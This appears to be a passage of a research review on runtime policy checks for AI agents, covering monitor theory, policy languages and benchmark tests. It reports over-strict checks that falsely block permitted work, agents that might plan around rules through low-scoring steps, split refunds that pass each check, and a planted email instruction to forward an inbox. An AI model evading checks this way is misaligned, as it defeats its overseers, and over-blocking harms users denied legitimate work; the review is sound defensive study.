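In a hypothetical case, an agent at a bank emails a client that the bank can't accept new work this month. If the agent sends this email only when a takeover is pending, a client who knows its habits can infer the takeover, but the client learns nothing if the agent would have sent the identical email anyway.

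Schneider notes that, in practice, monitors that claim to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule that also rules it out. The bank might forbid any agent that has read a deal file from writing to clients, which would also block a note about parking. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) observes that an attacker may also learn something from the fact that a run stopped. If the bank's agent stops replying only when a deal is pending, an attacker can infer the deal from the silence.

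Another approach, called secure multi-execution, is to run several copies of the program at different security levels. *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) lists it among the known techniques. The bank could use one copy of the agent, with no access to deal files, to write all messages to clients. Those messages could not depend on the files as long as the copies shared no memory. The bank would pay for the extra run, and that copy could not use a confidential fact even when a client was entitled to it.

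Researchers have also built monitors that compare several runs. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* describes a method for a monitor that follows a fixed number of runs at once and corrects their output. But for some requirements, observing more runs can never show whether the system complies. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) gives the example of a rule that every run must look to the public like some run that started from a public state. The monitor can neither confirm a breach nor rule one out, because a later run may match one that has no match so far, and a later run may also turn out to have no match at all.

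*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods including model checking, which examines a description of a system's possible behaviour. Model checking suits a small protocol better than an agent whose possible paths nobody can list.

### Policies as functions of the path

Kaptein and colleagues put runtime rules for agents into a single mathematical form. Each policy j is a function:

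```
π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ)  →  a number from 0 to 1
```

A is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose and risk class. P_i is the agent's execution path up to step i. s* is the action the agent proposes, including the input but not the output, which does not exist yet. Σ is a shared state that the policy engine maintains for the whole fleet. The result is the probability that carrying out s* would violate the policy.

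Ordinary access control is a special case of the function that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It returns 0 if that type is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. An agent allowed to read the customer database and to send email can therefore read the database and then send an email. A system prompt isn't a case of the function, because it calculates nothing about the proposed action.

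A path can run to thousands of steps, so the paper suggests that the engine keep a short summary: the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a human has approved, and how many steps the agent has taken. That is enough for the paper's example policies, but any summary limits what an engine can enforce. Ligatti and colleagues cite Fong's formal proof that restricting a monitor's memory restricts the rules it can enforce. For example, to stop an agent from working for two competing clients, the engine needs the clients' names, which this summary leaves out.

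### Two agents and an information barrier

The shared state matters most when a breach involves more than one agent. The table expands the earlier example of the bank's advisory and trading agents, and shows the verdicts of access control and of a barrier rule that uses the shared state.

| Step | Access control | Barrier rule | Shared state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory agent reads the file on a pending takeover | Allow | Allow | Advisory agent: deal side |
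| Trading agent reads the bank's share positions | Allow | Allow | Trading agent: trading side |
| Advisory agent asks the trading agent about shares in the target company | Allow | Deny | Unchanged |

The barrier rule returns 1 at the third step because the shared state puts the two agents on opposite sides.

Kaptein and his co-authors say that an engine can't evaluate this rule from one agent's path, but that depends on how the bank assigns the sides. If the bank had fixed every agent's side in advance, the engine would need only the advisory agent's path and the recipient's name. The engine needs the shared state when an agent's side depends on what it has read, or when a third agent carries the message.

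Suppose the advisory agent sends its question to a research agent that has never opened a deal file, and the research agent passes it to the trading agent. The engine can stop the second request only if it marked the research agent as belonging to the deal side when that agent received the first. The paper recommends that barrier tags pass back from a sub-agent to the agent that gave it the work. Here a tag would also have to pass forward with the request. But if every message carries tags, an agent that books meeting rooms for both businesses will soon have both tags, and the engine will then refuse most of its work.

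With a complete shared record, the engine can treat the fleet as one program with a single run, and the barrier becomes a safety property of that run. Monitors that can only stop a program have long enforced such barriers, which Ligatti and colleagues list under their older name, Chinese Wall policies. The rule still forbids contact rather than the flow of information, so the engine would refuse the advisory agent's request even if the question were about a meeting room.

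The record must also be up to date. According to the paper, Kyvvu's system lets copies of the shared state differ briefly before they agree, and it may miss violations when many agents act at once. If the record of the file read takes 200 milliseconds to reach the copy used to check the next request, a request sent after 100 milliseconds will pass. Stricter synchronisation would close this gap, but checks would have to wait for one another.

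In the paper's design, the engine updates the record only when a step finishes, which leaves another gap. If an agent starts two calls together, one to read the file and one to contact the trading agent, the engine could approve both because the record does not yet contain the tag. The engine could avoid this by recording the tag when it approves the read.

### Adding up many small risks

An engine with several policies needs one answer. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores like this:

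```
v = 1 − (1 − π_1) × (1 − π_2) × … × (1 − π_n)
```

The value v is the probability that the action violates at least one policy. If two policies return scores of 0.1 and 0.2, v is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28. If 100 policies each return 0.01, v is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63.

The value of v grows with the number of policies, up to a limit of 1, although the paper claims that it "does not grow artificially." If the company blocks any action with v above 0.5, an action that scores 0.01 on every policy passes with 68 policies and is blocked with 69. Among its open problems, the paper warns that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would block.

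Whether this growth is artificial depends on an assumption the formula makes, that violations of different policies are independent. If 100 policies carry separate risks of 1% each, the chance of at least one violation really is 63%. But a company's rules often respond to the same fact. A file with no label might raise the scores for privacy, confidentiality and export control together, and if that one doubt lies behind all 100 scores, the true probability may be only 1%. Without the independence assumption, the individual scores fix only a range:

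| Scores | v by the formula | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 100 scores of 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The scores may not be probabilities. Kyvvu's system treats them as measures of severity, and the paper, which reports no experiments of its own, says that nobody yet has enough labelled records of agents' behaviour to calibrate them.

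The problem disappears for most rules, because they return only yes or no. A single 1 makes v equal to 1, and zeros leave it unchanged, so the formula works just like Cedar's prohibitions. Graded scores need more care. The paper advises companies to run a new policy in a mode that only logs its results before letting it block anything.

Kaptein and colleagues also propose a risk budget for the fleet, a limit on the total expected number of violating tasks. With a budget of 0.1 and 5,000 tasks in progress, the average task can carry a risk of at most 0.00002. But the paper defines each task's contribution as the score of its final step. If an agent sends an outside email that scores 0.3 and then saves a note that scores 0, the task adds nothing to the total. The budget would have to accumulate risk across a task's steps to account for the email.

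### Duties, exceptions and classes of data

Joshi and colleagues argue that Rego and Cedar can decide whether an agent may act but cannot express much else that organisations put in their rules, including obligations, priorities between conflicting rules, and reasoning over classes of data.

Neither language has a built-in way to attach a duty to a permission. A policy author can write a second rule that checks whether the duty has been fulfilled, and connect it to the permission by hand. In AgenticRei, a policy can permit an agent to install software and attach a duty to notify the chief information security officer. The system registers the duty with a deadline before the agent receives the installation result, and raises an alarm if the deadline passes.

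It leaves compliance to the agent, though. It adds the duty's wording to the tool's result, so the duty reaches the model as text, much like a sentence in a system prompt. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that only issuing a duty is deterministic. They rely on deadlines and later audits for the rest, and propose that the recipient's system issue a signed receipt as proof.

A company can often avoid the difficulty by changing the order of events. If the privacy officer can be notified before the email goes out, a rule can block the email until the notice is on record, and either language can check for that. The gateway could also send the notice itself, as Ligatti's monitors insert actions. If the notice has to come after the email, the engine can at least block the agent's next outside email while a notice is overdue.

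Conflicts between rules have workarounds too. Suppose a company bans the export of regulated data but wants to exempt anyone with a waiver from the compliance office. In Cedar, a rule permitting exports by waiver holders would have no effect, because prohibitions override permissions. The author has to write the exception into the ban:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"ExportDataset",
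    resource
)
unless {
    context has waiver_issuer &&
    context.waiver_issuer == "compliance-office"
};
```

Without the line with "has", a request with no waiver field would cause an error, Cedar would skip the ban, and any general permission to export would apply. According to Cutler and colleagues, Cedar's validator can catch the missing line because it requires a rule to check that an optional field exists before reading it. The host program must also fill in the field from a verified credential, or an agent could claim to have a waiver.

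In Rego, the policy author can write any order of precedence into the rules. Rego and Cedar can therefore both produce the right outcome in this case, and Joshi and colleagues go too far in calling such policies inexpressible. AgenticRei adds a priority that exists as a separate, named rule, which the compliance office could own and an auditor could look up. In the Cedar version, the office has to edit somebody else's ban to create an exception, which is a minor nuisance for one exception but a serious one for 50.

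The complaint about classes of data is even weaker against Cedar, because its inherited membership works for records as well as users. Joshi and colleagues say that Cedar policy writers must write a condition for each type of health record or maintain a separate list. But if the application places each test result under "genetic tests", and "genetic tests" under "health information", one ban on the top group covers them all. A new record type needs a new entry in the data but no new rule. AgenticRei can build on existing detailed classifications for medicine and finance, which would save work in a hospital or a bank.

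Joshi and colleagues' language has extra features but, as they concede, still lacks static analysis, meaning tools that examine the rules before anyone uses them.

### What analysis of the rules can prove

Cedar's analysis tool searches for a request that would get different decisions from two sets of rules. If there is no such request, the tool can prove that the two sets give the same decision for every request and every state of the application's data.

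*How We Built Cedar* describes the tool's translation of rules into logic as sound, complete and decidable. This means the tool misses no differences, reports no false ones, and can in principle always determine whether a difference exists.

An engineer can use the same comparison to prove that no rule permits a particular action. Suppose she wants to be sure that interns can never export data. She copies the rule set, adds a ban on exports by interns, and compares the two versions. If they are equivalent, the ban changed nothing, so the original rules never allowed such an export.

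Each of these proofs covers a single request. The engineer might prove that nobody can export data without a recorded approval, while another rule lets agents record approvals. An agent could then approve its own export and carry it out, and the rules would allow both steps. To exclude this, she has to consider how permissions can change over a sequence of actions.

### Why no general test for leaking rights exists

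Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied such sequences with a table of rights. Each row stands for a subject, such as a running program, and each column for an object, such as a file or a subject. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give another program the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell where it was absent.

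They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether a given right can leak. The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A subject represents each square of the tape and owns the subject for the next square. The symbol on a square is represented by a right that its subject has over itself, and another right marks the machine's position and current state. Commands carry out the machine's moves and create a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape.

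The machine reaches its final state exactly when a particular right appears in the table. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which mathematicians had already proved impossible.

A platform on which agents create other agents and hand on permissions has the same features. Despite the theorem, the platform's owner may still be able to prove that a particular set-up is safe, as Harrison and colleagues stress. If no command adds the right to approve exports, that right can't leak, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the commands. If the commands can't create anything new, an algorithm can always determine whether the set-up is safe, although it would probably take far too long on a large table.

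They also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, but thought such systems too restricted to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected a faulty assumption in a proof about how hard that restricted problem is, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

The theorem does not apply to Cedar because Cedar handles an easier problem, with a fixed set of rules and a single request. A company that also wants assurance about delegation should keep its delegation rules simple, for example by never letting an agent delegate approval rights.

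### Actions that never reach the engine

All these guarantees assume that every relevant action passes through the enforcement point. Schneider states that the monitor must receive a correct and complete account of what the program does, and that the program must not be able to alter the monitor. His rule against sending after reading works only if the definition of "send" covers every way a message can leave, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

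For a conventional program, an engineer can try to list all the ways it can act. An agent that writes and runs code can create new ones during a task, so a list made at release may be out of date an hour later. Kaptein and colleagues propose storing a fingerprint of each agent's definition when the company registers it, then checking the current definition against that fingerprint at the start of every task. This would reveal a change made between tasks, but not one made during a task.

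A path-dependent rule can miss what generated code does, even when the agent submits the code to the engine. The engine may receive a script that reads ten files and contacts three servers as a single action, so the rule can't take account of the separate steps. Kaptein and his co-authors suggest running such code in a sandbox, a closed environment that reports each operation to the engine as its own step, but they describe connecting the sandbox to the engine as an open engineering problem. When another company hosts the agents, a customer may get only logs, and can then detect violations but not prevent them.

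The paper also assumes that agents don't plan around the rules. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable for the agents of the time, but fragile. An agent with a long memory and access to its own violation scores could learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low. They suggest that the engine could simulate where a path is heading before allowing the next step. But the simulation would probably need its own model, and they leave open whether the verdicts could then remain deterministic.

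## Tests of agents running under coded rules

Theory can determine which rules a check can enforce, but it takes experiments to find out how often agents propose forbidden actions, how often a check refuses a permitted one, and whether the agent can still finish its task after a refusal. Since 2025, several groups have compared agents' results on the same tasks with and without a policy check.

Many of these tests used τ²-bench, a public benchmark that simulates customer service. The agent receives a written company policy and chats with a customer, played by a second language model, while it looks up and changes records in a database. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that the agent must refuse the customer's request in some tasks and make the right change in others. The benchmark then compares the database with the correct final state. In the airline version, the booking tools carry out any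 well-formed request, even one that breaks the policy. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the airline's policy document warns twice that the booking software doesn't check the cancellation rules.

### Violations with and without a check

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four checks for the airline tasks. One allows a cancellation only if the fare, the timing, the insurance and the flights already taken permit it. The others cover baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent hasn't read. The researchers ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 50 tasks, five times each. It completed the task in 29.6% of attempts without the checks and 42.0% with them. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

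Refusing forbidden actions helps an agent complete tasks because a refusal gives it a reason to try something else. If a forbidden cancellation goes through, the database is left in the wrong state and the attempt fails, usually without any warning. In 78% of the small model's failures, no tool had reported an error. In one task, the customer gives a false time to obtain a cancellation. The check uses the database instead of the customer's claim, and agents with the checks got this task right in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 without them.

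A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and his co-authors didn't repeat the experiment and call the result suggestive. The checks blocked at least one action in 43 of the model's 250 attempts.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) counted how often agents broke rules with and without enforcement. A language model drafted 45 rules for the airline, retail and telecom versions of τ²-bench, and people corrected them. The rules were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. The team then tested five Qwen models, small enough for a laptop or a single server, on 278 tasks each. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 of roughly 1,400 conversations, when the rules were not enforced, and none when they were.

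The system stopped 1,702 calls over two rounds of testing, or about 850 a round. This is far more than the 33 violations it prevented, because most of the stopped calls would have done no harm. In 551 cases, the call didn't fit the agent's tools, usually because a telecom agent tried to operate the customer's phone. Agents also retried blocked calls. A company that measured its safety by the number of blocked calls would greatly overestimate what its policy engine achieved.

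*AgentSpec* (2025) tested hand-written rules on several kinds of agent, including one that controls a robot arm. Twelve rules covered 250 dangerous instructions, such as filling a mug and pouring it over a laptop. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto things on a list of what may get wet, prevented 96 of the dangerous scenarios by itself. With the rules in place, the robot carried out none of the dangerous instructions, compared with up to 79% of those in a single hazard category without them.

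Progent, a system from Berkeley, has a language model write new rules for each task. For example, if a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails and post the summary to Slack, the model writes rules that permit reading 20 emails and posting to that user's Slack account. If one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the engine blocks the forwarding because no rule permits sending email. The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more, but if a solver finds that they would permit anything extra, somebody has to approve them. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, found that 6% of rule changes needed approval on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks. Even when the system approved every change automatically, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. With a person reviewing the rules, it fell to zero.

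The table lists the main results. The second row for Sankar and colleagues covers attacks made directly in the request to the agent. Its results come from DTap, a benchmark in which attackers try to misuse agents.

| Test | Violations or successful attacks, without and with checks | Tasks completed, without and with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | Not counted | 29.6%, 42.0% |
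| Sankar and colleagues, customer service | At least 33 calls, 0 | 72.7%, 70.9% |
| Sankar and colleagues, attacks | 57.9%, 5.9% | 53.1%, 12.5% |
| *AgentSpec*, robot arm | 0 to 79% by type of hazard, 0% | 58.6%, 54.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | 39.9%, 1.0% | About the same |

### False blocks and lost work

The fall from 53.1% to 12.5% shows that a check can look safe because it permits very little. In that test, the agents were allowed to read records but not change them. Telecom tasks rarely needed changes, so completion stayed at about 75% while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In travel, finance and law, every task that needed a change failed. Sankar and his co-authors say the protection they measured in those fields is an upper bound, because a company that let its agents do useful work would also give attackers more to exploit.

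In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) measured the trade-off between preventing violations and completing tasks. They replayed recorded tool calls, with faults and misuse added, under five increasingly strict sets of rules. The loosest set prevented no violations and let 35.6% of tasks succeed. The strictest prevented 68.1% of violations but let only 6.7% of tasks succeed.

These are extreme settings, and carefully written rules reduce task completion much less. The robot arm in *AgentSpec* lost the ability to do about 7% of the safe tasks it could do before. In customer service, the loss depended partly on what the agent was told when a call was blocked. When Sankar and colleagues told it only that the call had not gone through, completion fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. When they also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm, completion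 was 70.9%, and the difference from the original 72.7% could be due to chance. The hints also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719.

An average over all the rules can conceal a very bad one. Reddy and colleagues compared each refused call with the benchmark's reference solution and counted a false block whenever the solution contained that call:

| Check | Refusals | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
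| Cancellation | 161 | 0 |
| Reading before changing | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage | 42 | 40 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

The baggage check was wrong 95% of the time, refusing legitimate requests. The set of checks that included it still raised completion by 12 points, but nearly all of that gain came from the cancellation check. A manager who looked only at the overall result would have kept the baggage check. The count may understate the checks' errors, because Reddy and colleagues would score a refusal as correct if the reference solution didn't need the call, even if the airline's policy allowed it.

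Sankar and colleagues' results show two other sources of false blocks. Two rules were stricter than the written policy and alone stopped 164 calls. Another 72 calls failed because of faults in the software that collects facts for the engine, which refuses an action when it can't get them. Reddy and colleagues instead let a call through if the check crashed, so a crash would cause a missed violation.

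*AgentSpec*'s test of a program-writing agent shows how much depends on the person who handles an escalation. The agent tried to run 422 programs across 25 categories of risk, and the rules flagged 333 of them for inspection. The researchers, acting as inspectors, judged 58 of the flagged programs, about one in six, to be harmless and let them run. Of those 58, 24 came from a single category, in which the agent had only unpacked stored data and printed it.

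Some checks aren't worth adding, such as those Reddy and colleagues added to the retail version of τ²-bench, where the tools already reject many forbidden requests. With the added checks, task completion fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The difference could be chance, but they traced most of it to a mistake in their code, which refused corrected requests that the retail tools would have accepted.

### Zero coded violations

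Sankar and colleagues report that no agent running under their 45 coded rules carried out a call the rules forbade. They also gave a language model every conversation and the written policy, and asked whether any completed action had broken the policy. The model flagged 9.7% of conversations without the coded rules, 5.6% with rules that only refused calls, and 6.5% with rules that also gave hints. The actions it flagged in the last two groups had all passed the coded rules.

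The team then examined the 88 conversations flagged in the version with hints. Some were violations that the engine missed because nobody had coded the requirements they broke. In others, the judge was wrong. For example, it flagged 18 activations of phone roaming even though the system's records showed that the customer's line was abroad. In a third group, the engine applied the rules correctly to false facts. The rules required the customer's confirmation, but the customer was simulated, so a separate model read the conversation to check whether the customer had confirmed. That model sometimes reported a confirmation that never happened.

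The judge flagged some conversations that were fine and presumably missed others that weren't, so its figures are a poor estimate of how many violations got through. But the audit shows that violations of the written policy occurred in the experiment even though the code was enforced perfectly.

In a hypothetical case, agents propose 100 actions that a company's handbook forbids. The code covers 80 of them, and the engine refuses all 80. The company's log therefore shows a success rate of 100%, while the true rate is 80%. The other 20 are logged as ordinary permitted actions, and further testing against the code will not find them.

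Researchers who write such code professionally also make mistakes. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) used coded rules to label 1,980 recorded conversations from an earlier version of the benchmark, then audited the labels against the text of the policies. One policy depended on whether the user had named a booking. The code checked for the six-character reservation number, but customers usually describe the trip instead. It also treated a booking through JFK as unnamed when the customer had said "New York". A spending rule wrongly added up catalogue prices, and other code counted an order number in a profile lookup as a change to the order. All of these programs ran without an error and produced the same wrong result every time.

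An agent can cause harm without making a tool call. In the attack tests by Sankar and colleagues, some attacks aimed only to make the agent write something harmful to a customer. In customer service and travel, these attacks worked 41.0% of the time without the rules and 30.2% with them. In medicine, five types of attack still succeeded between 21% and 37% of the time with the rules, including attacks that altered a diagnosis or made the agent ignore an allergy.

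*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every individual check but violate the policy as a whole, with no component at fault. One of the four types it describes is exceeding a cumulative limit. For example, if a company lets agents refund up to $100 without review, an agent could give one customer $900 in ten refunds of $90, each of which complies. Catching this requires a path-dependent rule, which takes the earlier refunds into account.

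Conditions can also change after the check. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 simulated robot trials. Their system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an approved action, the robot continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without monitoring during the action. Sending an email takes an instant, so this risk matters less for the customer-data rule than for rules on longer tasks, such as an hour-long database migration.

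### Checks judged by a language model

A coded check works well when the answer is in a field of a record. In *PROBE* (2026), a simulated flight-booking service with 20 policies, ordinary code can check 16 of them, such as passenger limits, pricing in dollars and restricted destinations. The other four depend on what somebody said in the conversation. For these, the designers initially had a language model help judge whether the agent had mentioned a premium option, suggested a round trip, obtained explicit confirmation or revealed internal pricing.

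*PolicyGuard* (2026) criticizes existing guards for deciding from the tool call alone, without access to the conversation. Its check gives a language model the whole conversation and the policy text before each change to a record. If something is missing, the model blocks the call and tells the agent what to ask next.

Published error rates vary widely. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) turned design documents for two company assistants, one in human resources and one in security, into written instructions for a judging model. They tested each assistant's judge on 100 inputs and 100 outputs. GPT-4o classified 68% to 73% correctly. Gemma 3 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, classified 32% to 42% correctly, worse than a coin toss. Kholkar and Ahuja argue that the larger model is a useful first line of defence because it blocks a high percentage of bad inputs. Their accuracy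 figures neither support nor refute this, because they combine false blocks and missed violations in one number.

A newer and larger judge did much better in Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*. They wrote 150 short cases based on EU and Austrian rules, covering public administration, company IT and data governance. Two people, working separately and without seeing any system's answers, decided whether each action should be allowed, reviewed or denied. The team compared their decisions with those of three policy engines (Open Policy Agent, Cedar and their own VeriWeave) and of Gemma 4 31B, a language model from Google:

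| System | Correct | Allowable actions sent to review | Forbidden actions sent to review | Wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three engines | 120 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 146 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The model scored higher than the three engines mainly because the policy they applied was too cautious. The engines use different languages and designs, but they got identical scores because they all applied the same policy faithfully. Before the two people made their decisions, the researchers had drafted provisional answers. These differed from the people's decisions on 30 cases, and in every one the researchers had chosen review where both people chose to allow. An engineer who rewrote the policy using those 30 cases might well bring the engines up to the model's score on this test, though not necessarily on another.

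The needless reviews covered 30 of the 80 actions that both people would have allowed. The invented company already needed 52 reviewers a day when only 0.5% of its actions went to a person.

The cases also don't look very hard. The two people agreed on all 150, which almost never happens when experts apply vague legal terms to difficult facts. The test therefore doesn't show how Gemma would do on harder cases, where open texture matters most and a model's reading of the context ought to help.

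Coded checks have a clear advantage in consistency. Sankar and colleagues replayed 7,720 decisions from their live runs and got the same answer every time. No comparable figure exists for the model judges. Kholkar and Ahuja averaged several runs without reporting how much the results varied, and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report a single run of Gemma, at the setting that makes its output least random. A company that wanted to use a model as a judge could easily measure its consistency by submitting the same 1,000 actions ten times and counting those that got different verdicts.

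A model judge also reads text that an attacker may have written. Shi and colleagues tested three models trained to detect planted instructions, and all three had high rates of both false alarms and misses on AgentDojo. Models are also slow. Gemma took 1.34 seconds per case, compared with 1.9 milliseconds for Open Policy Agent and 8.6 milliseconds for Cedar, though Gemma ran as a cloud service and the two policy engines did not. At that speed, the invented company's million daily decisions would take the model about 372 hours of processing.

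Progent combines the two approaches by having a model write rules that the engine then applies without exception. The uncertainty is therefore in whether the rules are right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that planted text may lead the model to loosen them. On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. The rules permitted those tools because the model that wrote them had failed to tell the difference.

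### Who wrote the rules and the tests

A high score means less when the same people wrote the rules and the questions. The main tests differ a good deal in this respect:

| Test | Author of the rules | Author of the test cases | Agents working together | Who judged the match with a written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | The researchers | Benchmark designers | 1 | Nobody directly |
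| Sankar and colleagues | A model and the researchers | Benchmark designers | 1 | A language model, from outcomes |
| *AgentSpec* | The researchers | Other researchers | 1 | The researchers |
| Shi and colleagues | A model, for each task | Other researchers | 1, and 7 in one test | Nobody directly |
| Mohsenzadegan and colleagues | The researchers | The researchers | None | Two annotators, from outcomes |

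In its main test, VeriWeave was right on 98.9% of 60,000 artificial cases and never wrongly allowed an action. But as Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge, the program that generated the correct answers used the same logic about evidence and review as VeriWeave itself. Two conventional access-control methods scored 59% and 49%, largely because they had no way to represent that logic. The test is a good check that VeriWeave's code does what its designers intended, but it can't show whether that design is right. On the 150 cases with human answers, VeriWeave's score fell to 80%.

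Using somebody else's benchmark helps, but the rules can still fit its tasks too closely. Reddy and colleagues wrote their checks from the airline policy and tried them on the same 50 tasks throughout. Their repeat experiment shows that the gain on those tasks wasn't luck, but it doesn't show that the checks would work on new ones. The rules in *AgentSpec* came from descriptions of the same risks that were in the test set. A fairer design would finalize the rules before other people write the tasks.

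Reddy and colleagues also didn't test whether a simpler fix, stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt, would have worked as well. It couldn't have helped with the customer who gave a false time, because the model had the rule but the wrong facts. It might have prevented the other failures.

Few tests directly compare coded rules with the written ones, and those are small. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* had a model turn the airline policy into 16 prohibitions in one go, then ran them on 33 test cases written by hand. The prohibitions gave the expected answer in 32 cases. The researchers based the expected answers on their own reading of the policy, without involving anyone from an airline.

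Of the 150 cases, 70 required review or denial, and neither the engines nor Gemma wrongly allowed any of them. But 70 cases are too few to rule out a low error rate. If they were a random sample of real cases, the true share wrongly allowed could still be as high as about 4%. At the invented company, if 1% of a million daily actions needed stopping, a 4% miss rate would let through 400 a day.

None of the tests involved anything close to a fleet of agents. The largest group, in an experiment by Shi and colleagues, had one coordinator and six specialists for tasks such as banking, travel and email. Their system stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. All seven agents worked for one user under one set of rules, so the test didn't include agents that must be kept apart, like the bank's advisory and trading agents. VeriWeave processed 40,040 requests without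 a failure, up to 32 at a time, but they came from a test program instead of agents, so the test measured only how the engine handles traffic.

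## What regulators ask for, and how much of it fits in a coded check

The airline policy in those tests deals mostly with fares, flight times and passenger numbers, which are already in a booking database. Regulators also use words like "effective" and "incompatible", and no database has a reliable field for either. How much of a regulation a company can code depends partly on whether people agree on what the regulation's words cover.

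### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly bans an ordinary car, but lawyers could argue about whether it bans bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this open texture, and he thought careful drafting could not remove it because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts.

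Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even the easy cases depend on the rule's purpose. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working wartime truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it would endanger nobody there, and Fuller thought the rule obviously didn't apply.

An engineer who codes the park rule has to pick something that software can test, such as whether the object has a number plate. The code then stops cars and admits bicycles. It also returns an answer for the memorial truck and the delivery robot, although the engineer considered neither. People can still argue about those cases, but the engine processes them as quickly as the easy ones, and the log entries look the same.

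### Wording and purpose in experiments

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested how much people weigh a rule's wording against its purpose. They recruited volunteers, many of them lawyers or law students, through social media. In one study, 200 people judged cases under four rules: no vehicles in the park, no shoes in the house, no sleeping at the station and no phones in class. Each case broke the rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither. For example, if the shoe rule exists to keep the floor clean, wearing brand-new shoes breaks only its wording, while walking in with muddy bare feet breaks only its purpose.

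| What the case broke | Estimated share who saw a violation |
|---|---|
| Wording and purpose | 93% |
| Wording only | 62% |
| Purpose only | 22% |
| Neither | 4% |

Participants with legal training gave similar answers, at 58% when a case broke only a rule's wording and 25% when it broke only the purpose. The park rule was the one exception to the pattern, probably because the case meant to break only its wording involved a toy car, which most people didn't count as a vehicle.

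Wording mattered more than purpose, which is encouraging for anyone who codes rules from their text. But more than a third of people would have let the new shoes in. If those people are right, an engine that refuses the shoes has made a false block, so anyone counting false blocks first has to choose how to read the rule.

People can also agree on the facts and still disagree about the rule. In another study, 272 volunteers considered a restaurant that had banned dogs to stop them from bothering customers. Of the volunteers, 90% thought a quiet dog broke the rule, 7% thought a goldfish did, and 48% thought a guide dog did. They rated the guide dog as clearly a dog and as little trouble to anyone, so better data about the dog would not have settled the disagreement.

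In a third study, roughly ten people judged each of 24 borderline cases. Everyone who judged the case about a 60 km/h speed limit rated it 7 out of 7, the highest rating for a violation. Another case involved a driver who dictated a text message to his phone, under a law against texting while driving. Its ratings averaged 3.1 and were spread widely across the scale.

The way the researchers asked the question also mattered. In the last study, 364 people gave nearly the same rating, about 3.5 out of 7, to cases that broke only a rule's wording and cases that broke only its purpose. When participants also had to say whether the person was morally to blame, the rating for wording-only cases rose to 4.6, while the rating for purpose-only cases stayed at 3.5. A company that surveys its staff to find out what its handbook means could get different answers by adding one question. The rules tested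 were mostly simple and invented, whereas regulations give readers more context but also longer and vaguer sentences.

### Rules, standards and predictable outcomes

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the answer in advance, from standards, which leave somebody to judge each case. "Do not exceed 60 km/h" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that a rule usually costs more to write, because somebody has to work out the answers beforehand, while a standard costs more each time somebody applies it. Rules therefore make more sense for conduct that happens often, so a company whose agents take a million actions a day has good reason to turn a regulator's standards into its own rules.

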